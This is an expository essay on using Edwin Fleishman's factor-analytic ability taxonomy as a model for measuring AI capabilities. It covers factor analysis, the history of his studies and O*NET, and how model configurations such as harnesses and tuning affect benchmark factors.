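# Fleishman's ability taxonomy as a model for measuring AI capabilities

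## Abilities, factors and what factor analysis does

Researchers measure AI capabilities mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. There are hundreds of benchmarks, and BIG-bench alone has 204 tasks, on subjects including physics, logic puzzles and social bias (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Those 204 scores are little help to a company that wants to know whether a model can check insurance claims, because probably none of the tasks is that job and the list doesn't show which scores are relevant to it. A profile of perhaps ten numbers would be more useful if they predicted how well the model would do on work it hadn't been tested on.

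Psychologists met the same problem with people, and one of the most sustained attempts to solve it came from Edwin Fleishman (1927–2021), an American industrial psychologist. From 1951 he studied perceptual and motor performance at a US Air Force research centre in Texas, where he also developed a programme to improve pilots' motor skills (Baker, *Obituary*). He moved to Yale in 1957, and from 1963 to 1975 he worked at the American Institutes for Research. There he started a programme to classify human tasks, which he counts among his major contributions in *Autobiography of Edwin A. Fleishman*. In *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, a report from that programme, Theologus, Romashko and Fleishman (1970) wrote that researchers could safely carry a result from one task only to tasks almost identical to it, a problem familiar to people who work with benchmarks. They proposed describing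 every task by the kinds and amounts of ability it requires. Two tasks with similar ability profiles should then produce similar performance. Theologus and Fleishman (1971), in a later report of the same series, wrote that this lets old tasks predict performance on new ones. The abilities came from factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores by a few unobserved variables.

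### Ability, skill and task

An ability is a relatively lasting capacity that affects performance on many tasks. A skill is proficiency at one task or a narrow group of tasks, and comes from training on them. Fleishman's encyclopedia article *Aptitude Testing* describes an ability as a general trait that may make a variety of specific skills easier to learn.

Landing a particular aircraft is a task, a pilot's proficiency at it after many hours of practice is a skill, and spatial orientation is an ability. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Abilities*, part of the US government's database of occupations, defines spatial orientation as knowing where you are in relation to your surroundings, or where other objects are in relation to you. Someone with excellent spatial orientation who has never sat in a cockpit cannot land a plane, but will probably learn to do it faster than most people. They will probably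 also do well at tasks unrelated to aircraft, such as finding the way out of an unfamiliar building.

One possible ability in an AI model is keeping track of things that change during a long text. It would help with tracing the values of variables through a computer program, reading a contract that has six amendments, and solving puzzles in which people swap objects and the solver must say who ends up with what. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of those puzzles and its puzzle score jumps. If its scores on programs and contracts stay the same, the model has gained a skill. If they rise as well, the training may have improved an ability. Researchers would need data to find out whether AI models have any ability of this kind.

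Theologus and colleagues use six tasks to explain how researchers infer an ability. People who do well on task A also do well on B and C, but not on D, E and F. The researcher postulates an ability that A, B and C share, then runs further studies to find its limits. The aim is to describe a wide variety of tasks with the fewest independent abilities. Everyday categories often don't match these abilities. "Problem-solving" is too broad to predict much, and "rotates control knob" is too narrow. Theologus and colleagues replace "strength" with at least three separate abilities, because people who do well on one kind of strength task often don't do well on another. A benchmark label like "reasoning" may also combine separate abilities.

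### The factor model

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores with a row for each test taker and a column for each test. The analyst standardises every column, so that 0 is the group's average and +1 is one standard deviation above it. The factor model is an equation for the scores of one test taker:

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of that test taker's scores. The much shorter list f holds the factor scores, which are the test taker's positions on the unobserved variables. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading measures how strongly a test's score depends on a factor, and it is the same for every test taker. The list e holds the part of each test score that the factors don't account for.

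With two factors, the equation for the first test is x₁ = λ₁₁f₁ + λ₁₂f₂ + e₁. If the two loadings are 0.8 and 0.1, a test taker who is one standard deviation above average on the first factor and average on the second should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the test. The leftover e₁ covers everything that affects the score on this test but not on the others, including chance and peculiarities of the test itself, such as an odd answer format or a batch of wrongly labelled answers.

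The equation becomes useful with one more assumption, which is that the leftovers are correlated neither with the factors nor with each other. Anything two tests have in common must then come from the factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, write the consequence, for factors that are uncorrelated with one another, as

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R is the table of correlations between tests and Ψ holds the variances of the leftovers on its diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. In words: to get the correlation between two tests, multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products. To get the share of a single test's variance that the factors explain, square its loadings and add those up. This share is the test's communality, and the unexplained remainder is its uniqueness. The analyst chooses a number of factors, and a computer searches for the loadings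 and leftover variances that come closest to the observed correlations. The content of the tests plays no part in the calculation.

### Four tasks, and three ways to describe them

Suppose a group of test takers attempts four tasks. Scores on tasks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.7, as do scores on tasks 3 and 4. Scores on every other pair of tasks correlate at 0.2.

Principal components are one way to see how much structure there is in these numbers. They are the weighted sums of the four scores, with squared weights adding up to 1, that vary as much as possible between test takers. The variance of each is an eigenvalue of the correlation table. Each standardised task has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. Scaled this way, the sum of all four scores has a variance of 2.1, and the contrast between the pairs, tasks 1 and 2 minus tasks 3 and 4, has a variance of 1.3. The difference between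 tasks 1 and 2 and the difference between tasks 3 and 4 each have a variance of 0.3. The first two components therefore account for 3.4 of the total variance of 4, or 85%.

Two factors are also enough to reproduce the correlations exactly. The tasks within a pair are interchangeable here, so their loadings can be equal. But more than one set of loadings does the job:

| Description | Loadings of tasks 1 and 2 | Loadings of tasks 3 and 4 | Correlation between the factors |
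|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast factor | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.67 and −0.50 | 0 |
| Two separate factors, A and B | 0.83 and 0.12 | 0.12 and 0.83 | 0 |
| Two correlated factors | 0.84 and 0 | 0 and 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the first row, the products for tasks 1 and 2 add up to 0.67² + 0.50², which is 0.70 after rounding. For tasks 1 and 3 they add up to 0.67² − 0.50², which is 0.20. The second row gives the same results from 0.83² + 0.12² and 2 × 0.83 × 0.12. In the third row, the pairs are related only through the correlation between the factors, and 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.29 is again 0.20. Every description also gives each task the same communality, 0.70.

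Moving from one of these descriptions to another is called rotation, because on a graph with the two factors as axes, the tasks stay in place and the axes turn. (In the third description, the axes also stop being perpendicular.) No amount of data on these four tasks could show which row is right, even though the first describes one broad ability plus a tendency to lean towards one type of task, and the second describes two largely unrelated abilities. A test taker who scores +1 on factor A and −1 on factor B in the second description is average on the general factor in the first, with a large score of 1.41 on the contrast. Both descriptions predict the same results: 0.71 above average on tasks 1 and 2, and 0.71 below on tasks 3 and 4.

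Analysts usually choose a rotation by convention. In 1935 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed looking for "simple structure", in which each test loads heavily on few factors and hardly at all on the others. Varimax, a common rotation method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, is designed for the same purpose and would give the second row. Simple structure makes factors easier to name, but it isn't evidence that the named things exist. The choice of rotation matters to someone who wants to publish a profile with a name on each line, but not to someone who only wants to predict scores using all the factors together.

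The weakness of factor scores is that the analyst can't observe them and has to estimate them from the test scores, usually by regression. For the general factor in the first row, the regression formula multiplies each of the four test scores by 0.32 and adds the results. This estimate captures about 86% of the variation in the general factor, and the estimate for the contrast factor captures about 77%. More tests per factor would raise both percentages.

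### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

Principal component analysis only computes the weighted sums. It is popular in computer science, often as a quick way to compress a table of benchmark scores, and people sometimes treat it as a version of factor analysis. Kearns uses the notation above to explain that principal component analysis, read as a factor model, is the same equation with e set to zero. All the variance in a test then counts as shared, including the part that comes from an odd answer format.

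For the four tasks, two principal components account for 85% of each task's variance, while two factors account for 70% and leave 30% as specific to the task. But the component loadings imply a correlation of 0.85 between tasks 1 and 2, when the actual correlation is 0.70. The estimate is too high because the components treat some task-specific variance as shared.

This is a practical concern for AI benchmarks because small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift scores substantially. Kearns argues that the factor model can account for such effects separately from the ability estimates. Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis for a similar reason, because a single unusual benchmark with a large spread of scores can dominate a principal component. Principal components can still be useful for forecasting. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues (2024) in which three components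 carried about 97% of the variance in 7 benchmarks across 77 models, and forecast results on harder tasks better than model size or training compute did. The two methods give similar results when there are many tests with little specific variance. The difference matters most for Fleishman's purpose, where each dimension is supposed to represent something that many tasks share.

### Factors describe differences between test takers

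Correlations exist only where scores vary, so factor analysis can find only abilities that, as Fleishman writes in *Aptitude Testing*, "distinguish people". Suppose the members of a new group differ on factor A as before but all have exactly the same level of factor B. The correlation between tasks 3 and 4 falls from 0.70 to about 0.05, because nearly all the variation they shared has gone. An analyst who saw only this group would find no factor B, even though both tasks depend on B as much as before. Similarly, if every AI model in a sample writes grammatical English equally well, the analysis will produce no grammar factor, however much the tasks depend on grammar. A list of factors therefore describes only the ways in which one collection of test takers differs, and it can leave out very important capacities that they share.

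Factor scores are relative for the same reason. *Aptitude Testing* gives the example of a vocabulary test on which 75% correct may be excellent for high-school students but only average for college graduates. A factor score of 0 is the average of whichever sample the analyst used. Adding a dozen stronger AI models to the sample lowers the scores of all the older models, even though those models have not changed.

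The opposite error is also possible, because anything that varies between test takers and affects many tests at once will produce a factor, whether or not it is an ability. Kearns's main example is model size. AI models with more adjustable parameters do better at most things, and humans have no comparable design setting that drives their scores on nearly every test. In a 2023 analysis of 29 language models by Burnell and colleagues, the factor that explained the most shared variance correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kearns suspects that such factors are largely proxies for size. That may go a little too far, since size could well improve scores by raising a real and very broad ability. A correlation of 0.70 fits either reading, and factor analysis alone is not enough to decide between them.

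### From people to AI models

Fleishman's scheme can be applied to AI by treating models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. Maimon and colleagues did this with 60 language models from 24 families (a family being models from one developer or lineage) and 44 tasks. They extracted eight factors, which they gave names such as "Domain QA" and "Grad-level reasoning". They call the factors "skills", though in Fleishman's vocabulary they would be candidate abilities. The groupings often cut across the tasks' apparent subjects. GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and TriviaQA, which covers trivia, are both question-answering benchmarks but fell under different factors, while a mathematics benchmark shared a factor with one for summarising stories. Maimon and colleagues say that the analogy with human testing is mathematical rather than cognitive. When Fleishman inferred a common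 process from correlated performances, he could at least assume that his subjects were built alike, which cannot be assumed of AI models from 24 families.

The number of dimensions is also unclear. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor in the scores of 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks. That factor explains 75% of the variance and has loadings above 0.76 on every benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports three factors from only eight benchmarks, across 134 models. Those eight benchmarks concern safety, and scores on some of them are negatively correlated. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless requests that look harmful. One, three and eight factors are all defensible for the tests and models used. Maimon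 and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number, even for their own data.

Someone must then interpret each dimension. In the eight-factor study, language models proposed names after reading summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. A name chosen this way summarises the loadings but has not yet been tested independently, for example by using it to predict the score on a new task that should require the named ability.

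It is also unclear whether a benchmark depends on the same abilities to the same degree in different developers' model families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates one table of loadings for four abilities and lets the levels of those abilities vary between families. This is a sensible starting point, but using a single table means assuming that each benchmark depends on the abilities in the same way in every family.

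Finally, the dimensions may not last. Fleishman's experiments showed that the abilities behind performance on a task change as people practise it, and developers keep training AI models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The set of models being tested also changes quickly. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models and a common source of data for these analyses, stopped taking submissions in March 2025 with 4,576 models on its second version. Kearns reports that its creators considered its six benchmarks obsolete because they did not assess the reasoning and agentic capabilities in which newer models were improving.

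## How Fleishman built and tested his list of abilities

In 1954 Fleishman published a factor analysis of 38 psychomotor tests taken by 400 people. Psychomotor tests measure movements that people guide with their senses. In the Precision Steadiness test, the subject pushed a long stylus through a straight passage at arm's length and tried not to touch the sides. Other tests measured how fast people could tap on a pair of plates or react to a sight or sound. Fleishman found twelve factors, two of them doubtful, and rotated them to simple structure.

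Some of these factors are very distinct. Theologus and colleagues reprinted the loadings for eight of them in their 1971 report. The two simple reaction-time tests load 0.73 and 0.68 on one factor, and no other test loads above 0.25 on it. Dexterity split into two factors. Four scores from the Purdue pegboard test load between 0.46 and 0.61 on finger dexterity but only 0.13 to 0.21 on manual dexterity. The Santa Ana test has the opposite pattern, loading 0.16 on finger dexterity and 0.47 on manual dexterity. The division isn't perfectly sharp, since the turning part of the Minnesota test loads 0.34 on one and 0.38 on the other.

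A single analysis can reflect an odd choice of tests, so Fleishman ran a long series of linked studies. Theologus and colleagues describe the method in the 1970 report. The researcher designs tasks that should require a suspected ability, then runs later studies that keep some of the old tests as reference points and deliberately change the tasks. In 1957, for example, Fleishman rotated the display in a choice-reaction task so that it no longer lined up with the controls. With successive rotations, the main ability behind performance changed from perceptual speed to spatial orientation, and then to visualization. This is better evidence than a factor loading alone, because Fleishman changed the task and saw a different ability become important.

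In *Factorial Analysis of Complex Psychomotor Performance and Related Skills*, Fleishman and Hempel (1956) analysed 16 tests that used apparatus, 7 printed tests that might have replaced them, and a measure of success in flying training. They found nine factors, some of which only the apparatus tests measured. Over the whole programme, Fleishman identified ten psychomotor and nine physical abilities, which accounted for most of the variance in performance on several hundred tasks.

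The linked design has a weakness. *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability* (Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre, 1999) points out that Fleishman never tested a single group of people on all his psychomotor factors, because such a study would have cost too much. Each study could show that a few abilities differed from one another, but if two abilities never appeared in the same study, nobody could calculate the correlation between them to check whether they were independent.

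### From factors to a list

The project behind the 1970 report needed a list that covered nearly all human work, not just movement. Theologus and colleagues took 19 cognitive and perceptual abilities from surveys by two other psychologists, Guilford and French, choosing those that had each appeared in at least ten studies. They merged these with Fleishman's psychomotor abilities and showed the result to colleagues, who wanted a more comprehensive list, so they added physical and sensory abilities. Then they went through a range of published experiments and found parts of tasks that the list didn't cover. They added a further group of abilities for these, including attention and time-sharing (dealing with several sources of information at once), which brought the total to 49.

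The last additions are sensible, but they rest on a different kind of evidence. At least ten studies supported each of the 19 cognitive and perceptual abilities. Time-sharing was added because psychologists looked at tasks and thought people needed it. According to the report, researchers had not studied abilities like this much.

A list of 49 abilities is long for a report that aimed to find the "fewest independent ability categories", and the team also tried a shorter one. They combined similar abilities into 12 broad ones, so that two kinds of associative memory became "memory", and randomly assigned 18 staff members to judge six tasks with either the short list or the long one. The long list described the tasks in more detail, and the judges using it agreed with each other as well as those using the short list did, so the team dropped the short list.

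That is a fair reason to choose the longer list as a vocabulary. But a longer list will nearly always allow a more detailed description, and the comparison used no performance data, so it couldn't show whether 49 abilities would predict anything that 12 would not.

The treatment of memory shows how much the length of the list depended on judgement. The judges thought two memory abilities were too few, so the team read the literature and defined five that seemed logically distinct. The judges in the next study found these inadequate too. The team looked for a factor-analytic study that would settle how to divide memory but found none, and the staff could not agree on definitions of their own. They ended up with a single ability, memorizing new information during a task.

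| Version | Abilities | Memory abilities | Sensory abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long list | 49 | 2 | Included |
| First pilot study | 50 | 5 | Included |
| Second pilot study | 37 | 1 | Left out |
| Fleishman Job Analysis Survey and O*NET | 52 | 1 | Included |

The team dropped the sensory abilities from the second pilot study because defining them properly would have taken a major effort, and the team first wanted to know whether the rating method worked at all.

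### How well judges agreed

An ability list is useful for describing jobs only if different people give the same job similar ratings. In the first pilot study, 25 staff members rated six tasks on all 50 abilities, which took about five hours. Another 32 judges, all experts in psychological measurement, rated three tasks each. The tasks included flying a helicopter, controlling air traffic and recognising letters in a laboratory. For each ability, judges marked whether the task didn't require it, required as much as an average person has, or required more.

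Theologus and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the tasks, as opposed to disagreement between the judges. It would be 1 if all the judges gave identical ratings to tasks that differed, and 0 if the ratings were pure noise. If a single judge's ratings have reliability r₁, the average of k judges has reliability

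rₖ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

because the judges' separate errors partly cancel out. For the staff panel, some of the results were:

| Ability | One judge | Five judges | All 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Precision | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Induction | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Verbal Comprehension | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Control Precision, the ability to make fine adjustments to a machine's controls, was the only ability that single judges rated with consistent reliability. Its reliability in the two expert groups was 0.75 and 0.78. Verbal Comprehension scored 0.11 and 0.15 in those groups, so expertise in measurement didn't help much. The 0.71 in the last column comes from averaging 25 ratings that are each very unreliable on their own. It means only that another panel of 25 similar people would probably produce similar averages. Those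 averages could still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove a misconception that all the judges share.

Much of the agreement was about abilities that a task plainly didn't need. The team counted the judges as agreeing when at least 80% of them gave exactly the same rating. The staff agreed on 132 of the 300 combinations of task and ability, and in 124 of those they agreed that the task didn't require the ability. For Originality, one expert group got a perfect reliability of 1.00 because every judge rated every task zero. Full profiles from individual judges also differed widely. Depending on the task, only 2% to 14% of the pairs of staff judges produced significantly similar profiles.

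The judges' comments suggested two causes. Some abilities overlapped, so one judge would attribute part of a task to one ability and another judge would attribute it to a similar one. The rating categories also referred to an "average person" without specifying whether that person had practised the task, which matters because the abilities that performance depends on change with practice.

For the second pilot study, the team rewrote the definitions, cut the list to 37 abilities and introduced a seven-point scale. They also wanted example tasks to mark the high, middle and low parts of each scale. Two panels came up with about 1,000 examples, 18 graduate students rated them, and the team generally kept the ones the students agreed on most. Then 19 graduate students used the scales with the examples and 22 used them without.

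The examples made no difference to reliability, but the ratings improved overall. A single judge's reliability for Verbal Comprehension rose to 0.49 with the examples and 0.40 without them. The report attributes the improvement to better definitions, scales and instructions, which may be right, but the team had also replaced two of the three laboratory tasks with driving a car and playing basketball. A more varied set of tasks makes judges look more reliable, since it's easy to agree that basketball takes more explosive strength than air traffic control.

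Even in this version, single judges were unreliable at rating deductive and inductive reasoning. Their reliability in the two groups was 0.10 and 0.20 for deductive reasoning and 0.12 and 0.17 for inductive reasoning, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for mathematical reasoning. It's much harder to tell from a task's description how much induction it takes than to tell that it involves mathematics. Rating AI benchmarks this way could run into the same problem.

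### Do the ratings match the factors?

In the 1971 study, nine male university students read descriptions of the 38 tests from 1954 and rated each test on the 37 scales. For each rating, they estimated the lowest level of the ability at which someone could do the task without errors. Theologus and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the factor loadings. If the scales measure the abilities that Fleishman had found, a test with a high loading on finger dexterity should also get a high rating for it.

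The comparison covered the eight of the twelve factors whose definitions seemed to correspond to a scale. Most of the pairs have matching names, but psychologists can change their minds about what to call a factor. The factor called Spatial Relations was paired with the scale for Choice Reaction Time, and Psychomotor Coordination was paired with Control Precision.

The judges' ratings matched the factor loadings well for several abilities. The three tests with the highest loadings on arm-hand steadiness also received the three highest ratings for it, and all seven tests with loadings above 0.30 on finger dexterity were among the nine rated highest for that ability. The match was worse for wrist-finger speed. The two tapping tests that best represented this factor, each with a loading of 0.74, ranked only about 15th and 19th in the ratings. For speed of limb movement, the overall match was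 poor until the team removed three tests that involved the legs, after which the correlation was 0.36. Removing them was reasonable because the original factor concerned only arm movements, but the team did it after seeing the poor result.

The judges' most common error was giving a high rating to a test with a low loading. For reaction time, they correctly rated the two pure reaction-time tests highest, but they also rated 17 other tests 2 or higher even though those tests had loadings below 0.30. The 17 included nearly all the pegboard tests. The reliability of the nine judges' average rating was 0.01 or lower on three of the eight scales (choice reaction time, reaction time and speed of limb movement) and between 0.64 and 0.78 on the other five.

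Some of the false positives may not be errors, because the judges were estimating the minimum level of an ability that the task requires, while a loading reflects only differences between the people tested. Placing pegs quickly may well require decent reaction time, but if everyone in the sample had enough of it, the loading would be close to zero. The team treated the mismatches as rating errors that more training or clearer instructions might reduce. Better training could improve the judges' agreement, but requirements and loadings would still be different quantities.

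### Do the ratings predict performance?

The other half of the 1971 study is the source of its best-known number, a correlation of 0.64 between ability ratings and performance. For 27 of the 38 tests, the team could express the average result as units completed per second. The unit was whatever the test counted. On the two-plate test, for instance, people made 717 taps in 180 seconds, or 3.98 per second. A regression then looked for the weighted sum of ability ratings that came closest to these speeds:

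speed = 5.03 − 2.37 × gross body coordination − 0.96 × manual dexterity − 0.74 × arm-hand steadiness

All the weights are negative, so the more of these abilities a test seemed to require, the fewer units people completed per second. The equation predicts people's average speed on each test, but it doesn't predict which people do well. Some of the predicted difference in speed between tests comes from the size of the unit, since placing a pin takes more work than making a tap.

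The correlation between the predicted and actual speeds was 0.69, or 0.64 after a correction for the small sample. The corrected figure is still too high. Any regression fits some of the noise in its data, and with 27 cases even three columns of random numbers would explain about 12% of the variance on average. The correction allows for this, but it assumes that the team picked three scales in advance. The team started with 37 scales and cut these to six, using the reliability of each scale, the spread of its ratings and its "logical relationship" to performance. A stepwise procedure then kept the three that best fitted the same 27 results. Choosing scales by their fit to the results favours those that happen to match the noise, and the correction doesn't cover this.

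The 27 tests are also less varied than their number suggests, because several are versions of one another, including four that come from the same pegboard. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to some of the tests and predicting the speeds of the others. Theologus and colleagues recommended this but did not do it. Their result is a reason to take the ratings seriously, but 0.64 isn't a good estimate of how well the equation would work on new tasks.

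### The Job Analysis Survey and O*NET

Fleishman published a fuller set of scales in 1975, and these later became the Fleishman Job Analysis Survey. The survey covers 52 abilities: 21 cognitive, 10 psychomotor, 9 physical and 12 sensory. It includes the sensory abilities again and splits verbal comprehension and expression into spoken and written forms. For each ability, someone who knows the job reads a definition and rates the job from 1 to 7, using example tasks as a guide. The examples for oral comprehension are understanding a lecture on metaphysics, the instructions for a sport, and a television commercial.

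In the 1990s the US Department of Labor adopted the 52 abilities for the database that became O*NET, which was meant to replace its Dictionary of Occupational Titles. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), the research team wrote descriptions of 1,122 occupational units for the prototype's field test and developed scales for rating each unit on every ability. The O*NET version uses simpler language and adds a rating of how important the ability is to the job. To save reading time, it omits the tables that distinguish each ability from similar ones. The 1970 team had introduced those distinctions because judges kept confusing the abilities. Trained occupational analysts now supply O*NET's ability ratings, partly out of concern that workers might exaggerate their jobs' requirements to influence pay or training.

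Later evidence on reliability is much better than the evidence from 1970. Panels of 15 or more workers typically reach a reliability of 0.80 or higher. When workers, supervisors and job analysts rate the same job, their ability profiles usually correlate between about 0.7 and 0.9. In a 1992 dissertation, Bayer found that example tasks improved reliability, contrary to the second pilot study. Bayer also found that rating a job as a whole gave nearly the same profile as rating its tasks one at a time.

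There is also stronger evidence that the ratings are related to something beyond the judges' own opinions. In one study of materials handling, ratings of how much physical ability the tasks required correlated 0.88 with the mechanical work involved. In a 1993 project on Air Force and nuclear plant jobs, combinations of ability ratings predicted how error-prone the tasks were, with correlations of 0.60 and above. Those correlations held up in cross-validation, which makes them more convincing than the 1971 result, although the nuclear plant error rates were experts' estimates, not recorded errors. Fleishman and his collaborators did much of this research themselves.

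But none of these results shows that there are 52 separate abilities. Judges could agree perfectly about how much rate control and how much control precision a job needs, and their ratings could predict errors, even if people who are good at one were always good at the other. To find out whether two abilities are separate, researchers have to test the same people on both.

### One psychomotor ability or several?

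Chaiken and colleagues, three researchers at a US Air Force laboratory, did this for the four psychomotor factors they considered most important. These were control precision, multi-limb coordination, rate control (matching one's movements to a target that changes speed or direction) and response orientation (quickly choosing the right movement for a signal). They wrote 18 computer tests, four or five for each factor, including a version of the apparatus test that had the highest loading on that factor in Fleishman's work. In two sessions, 161 temporary workers aged 18 to 27 took the tests with a joystick and foot pedals.

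The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which tests may load on which factors, so theories can be compared by how well they fit the data. One model had a single general factor behind all 18 tests. Another had Fleishman's four factors, each connected only to its own tests and free to correlate with the others. If all six correlations between the factors equal 1, the four factors are the same factor and the second model is equivalent to the first. The researchers could therefore fix the correlations at 1 and see how much worse the fit became.

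The fit barely changed. In the data from 133 participants, chi-square, the usual measure of misfit, rose by 10.2 in the first session and 5.7 in the second, both below the 12.6 needed for significance at the 5% level. If there were really only one factor, chance alone would produce a rise of about 6.

Chaiken and colleagues also tested a model that kept the general factor and added the four narrower ones underneath it. This model fit significantly better, but its factor loadings made little sense. Only six of the 18 tests loaded significantly on the narrower factor they belonged to in the first session, and only seven did in the second. They concluded that a general psychomotor factor best described their tests.

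Fleishman found so many factors partly because of rotation. Before rotation, the first factor in his 1954 data had an average loading of about 0.43 across the tests, which is nearly a fifth of the variance in a typical test. Rotating to simple structure spreads that shared variance over the other factors, so a general factor and a contrast can become two separate abilities. Fleishman followed the standard practice of his time and interpreted only the rotated factors. When Chaiken and colleagues reanalysed his correlations with a general factor and his own factors together, all but one of the tests loaded significantly on the general factor, and Fleishman's factors were also significant. His original data therefore support a general ability and several narrower ones, but not the fully independent abilities sought in the 1970 report.

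The general psychomotor factor also overlapped heavily with cognitive ability. Its relationship with a general factor from the cognitive tests was about 0.7, and people who were good at judging short intervals of time also did better on the psychomotor tests. The general cognitive factor and time judgment together accounted for a little over half of the psychomotor factor's variance. The division between cognitive and psychomotor abilities, the broadest in Fleishman's scheme, is much less complete than the layout of the list suggests.

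There are good reasons not to treat this study as a refutation. It covered only four of the 52 abilities, and left out strength, stamina, steadiness and finger dexterity, which seem more likely to be separate from general ability. All the tests used the same computer and controls, which could make different abilities look alike. The researchers reply that the cognitive tests correlated strongly with the psychomotor factor even though they didn't use the joystick or pedals. This is a good argument that the general factor isn't only joystick skill, but the shared equipment could still have hidden smaller differences between abilities. The sample was small for detecting such differences, and the model with one general factor didn't fit well either. Its fit index was 0.88 in the first session and 0.87 in the second, below the recommended minimum of 0.90 that the researchers cite.

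Fleishman's physical abilities have held up better. In 1993 Myers and colleagues ran confirmatory analyses on a wide range of physical tests and recovered six of them, including static strength, explosive strength and stamina, in both men and women. The psychologist John Carroll, in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), used 18 of Fleishman's psychomotor and physical abilities to classify the factors from his own survey of the field. This suggests that the categories weren't peculiar to Fleishman's laboratory, though it doesn't test whether the abilities are independent.

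Carroll's theory of cognitive abilities also suggests how both sides could be right. It has many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones above them and a single general ability at the top. Fleishman's list would then describe the bottom level, where abilities should correlate according to the theory. They can still be worth listing separately, because a job may require one without another. An employer hiring electricians needs to know that the job involves telling colours apart, even if people with good colour vision also tend to see well in other ways. O*NET does sort its abilities into intermediate groups, such as "fine manipulative abilities", but Fleishman and his colleagues offered these mainly as an aid to understanding. They had not done the factor analysis that would show whether the psychomotor abilities group that way.

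Copying Fleishman's procedure for AI models would therefore take more than factor analysis. Factor analysis gave him most of his candidate abilities, but psychologists filled the gaps and set the boundaries between abilities, and rating scales connected the abilities to jobs. The resulting list is comprehensive, but nobody has shown that it is close to the shortest list that would work. An AI profile made in the same way would probably also cover most kinds of work, but many of its scores could be correlated across models.

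## Choosing the AI models and tasks to analyse

Fleishman chose the people and the tests for his 1954 score table, in which each of the 400 rows was a person. Someone who builds the same kind of table for AI also has to decide what a row represents. That decision and the choice of models and benchmarks can each create or hide a factor before any factor analysis begins.

### What counts as one test taker

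ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions. An AI system has to explore each game, work out its goal and reach it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another in November 2026. The setups differed in their harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes two setups for testing models. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long. Keeping only notes can make a model do worse, as it would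 a person playing most games.

The harness can change which model scores higher. In the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to list adapter scores for the leading models, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

The reasoning budget also affects scores. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. More effort didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low". Effort settings also affect broader rankings. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads one composite index at its maximum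 setting, but that the leading models are tied if Fable runs one setting lower.

OpenAI and ARC Prize have argued about which setup is right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* blames the harness for discarding the model's reasoning and cutting off old history, although OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both available. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps the comparison fair. The two sides want to measure different things. The adapter score is more useful to a company that plans to buy the product, because it is closer to how the product will run. The standard score is better for comparing models that get identical support, although the same interface may still suit one developer's training methods better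 than another's.

Tools raise the same problem. In a third harness, GPT-6 Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solver for one of the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

An analyst must also choose between base models, which have learned only to predict text, and models that developers have tuned further, for example to follow instructions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and estimated a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Instruction tuning was associated with much higher scores on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following, and with lower scores on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of multi-step "soft" reasoning. The IFEval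 result was very stable, but the MuSR result was much less so. Analysing base and tuned models together could therefore produce a factor that contrasts these two benchmarks, and that factor might disappear if the analyst kept only the tuned models.

The sensible unit of analysis is a complete configuration, meaning a model version with its tuning, tools, reasoning budget and harness. The analyst should keep configurations as similar as possible across the rows of the dataset, or at least record them. If half the configurations preserve reasoning between steps and half don't, every task that takes many steps may load on a common factor, and someone will probably mistake this effect of the setup for planning ability.

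### Near-copies

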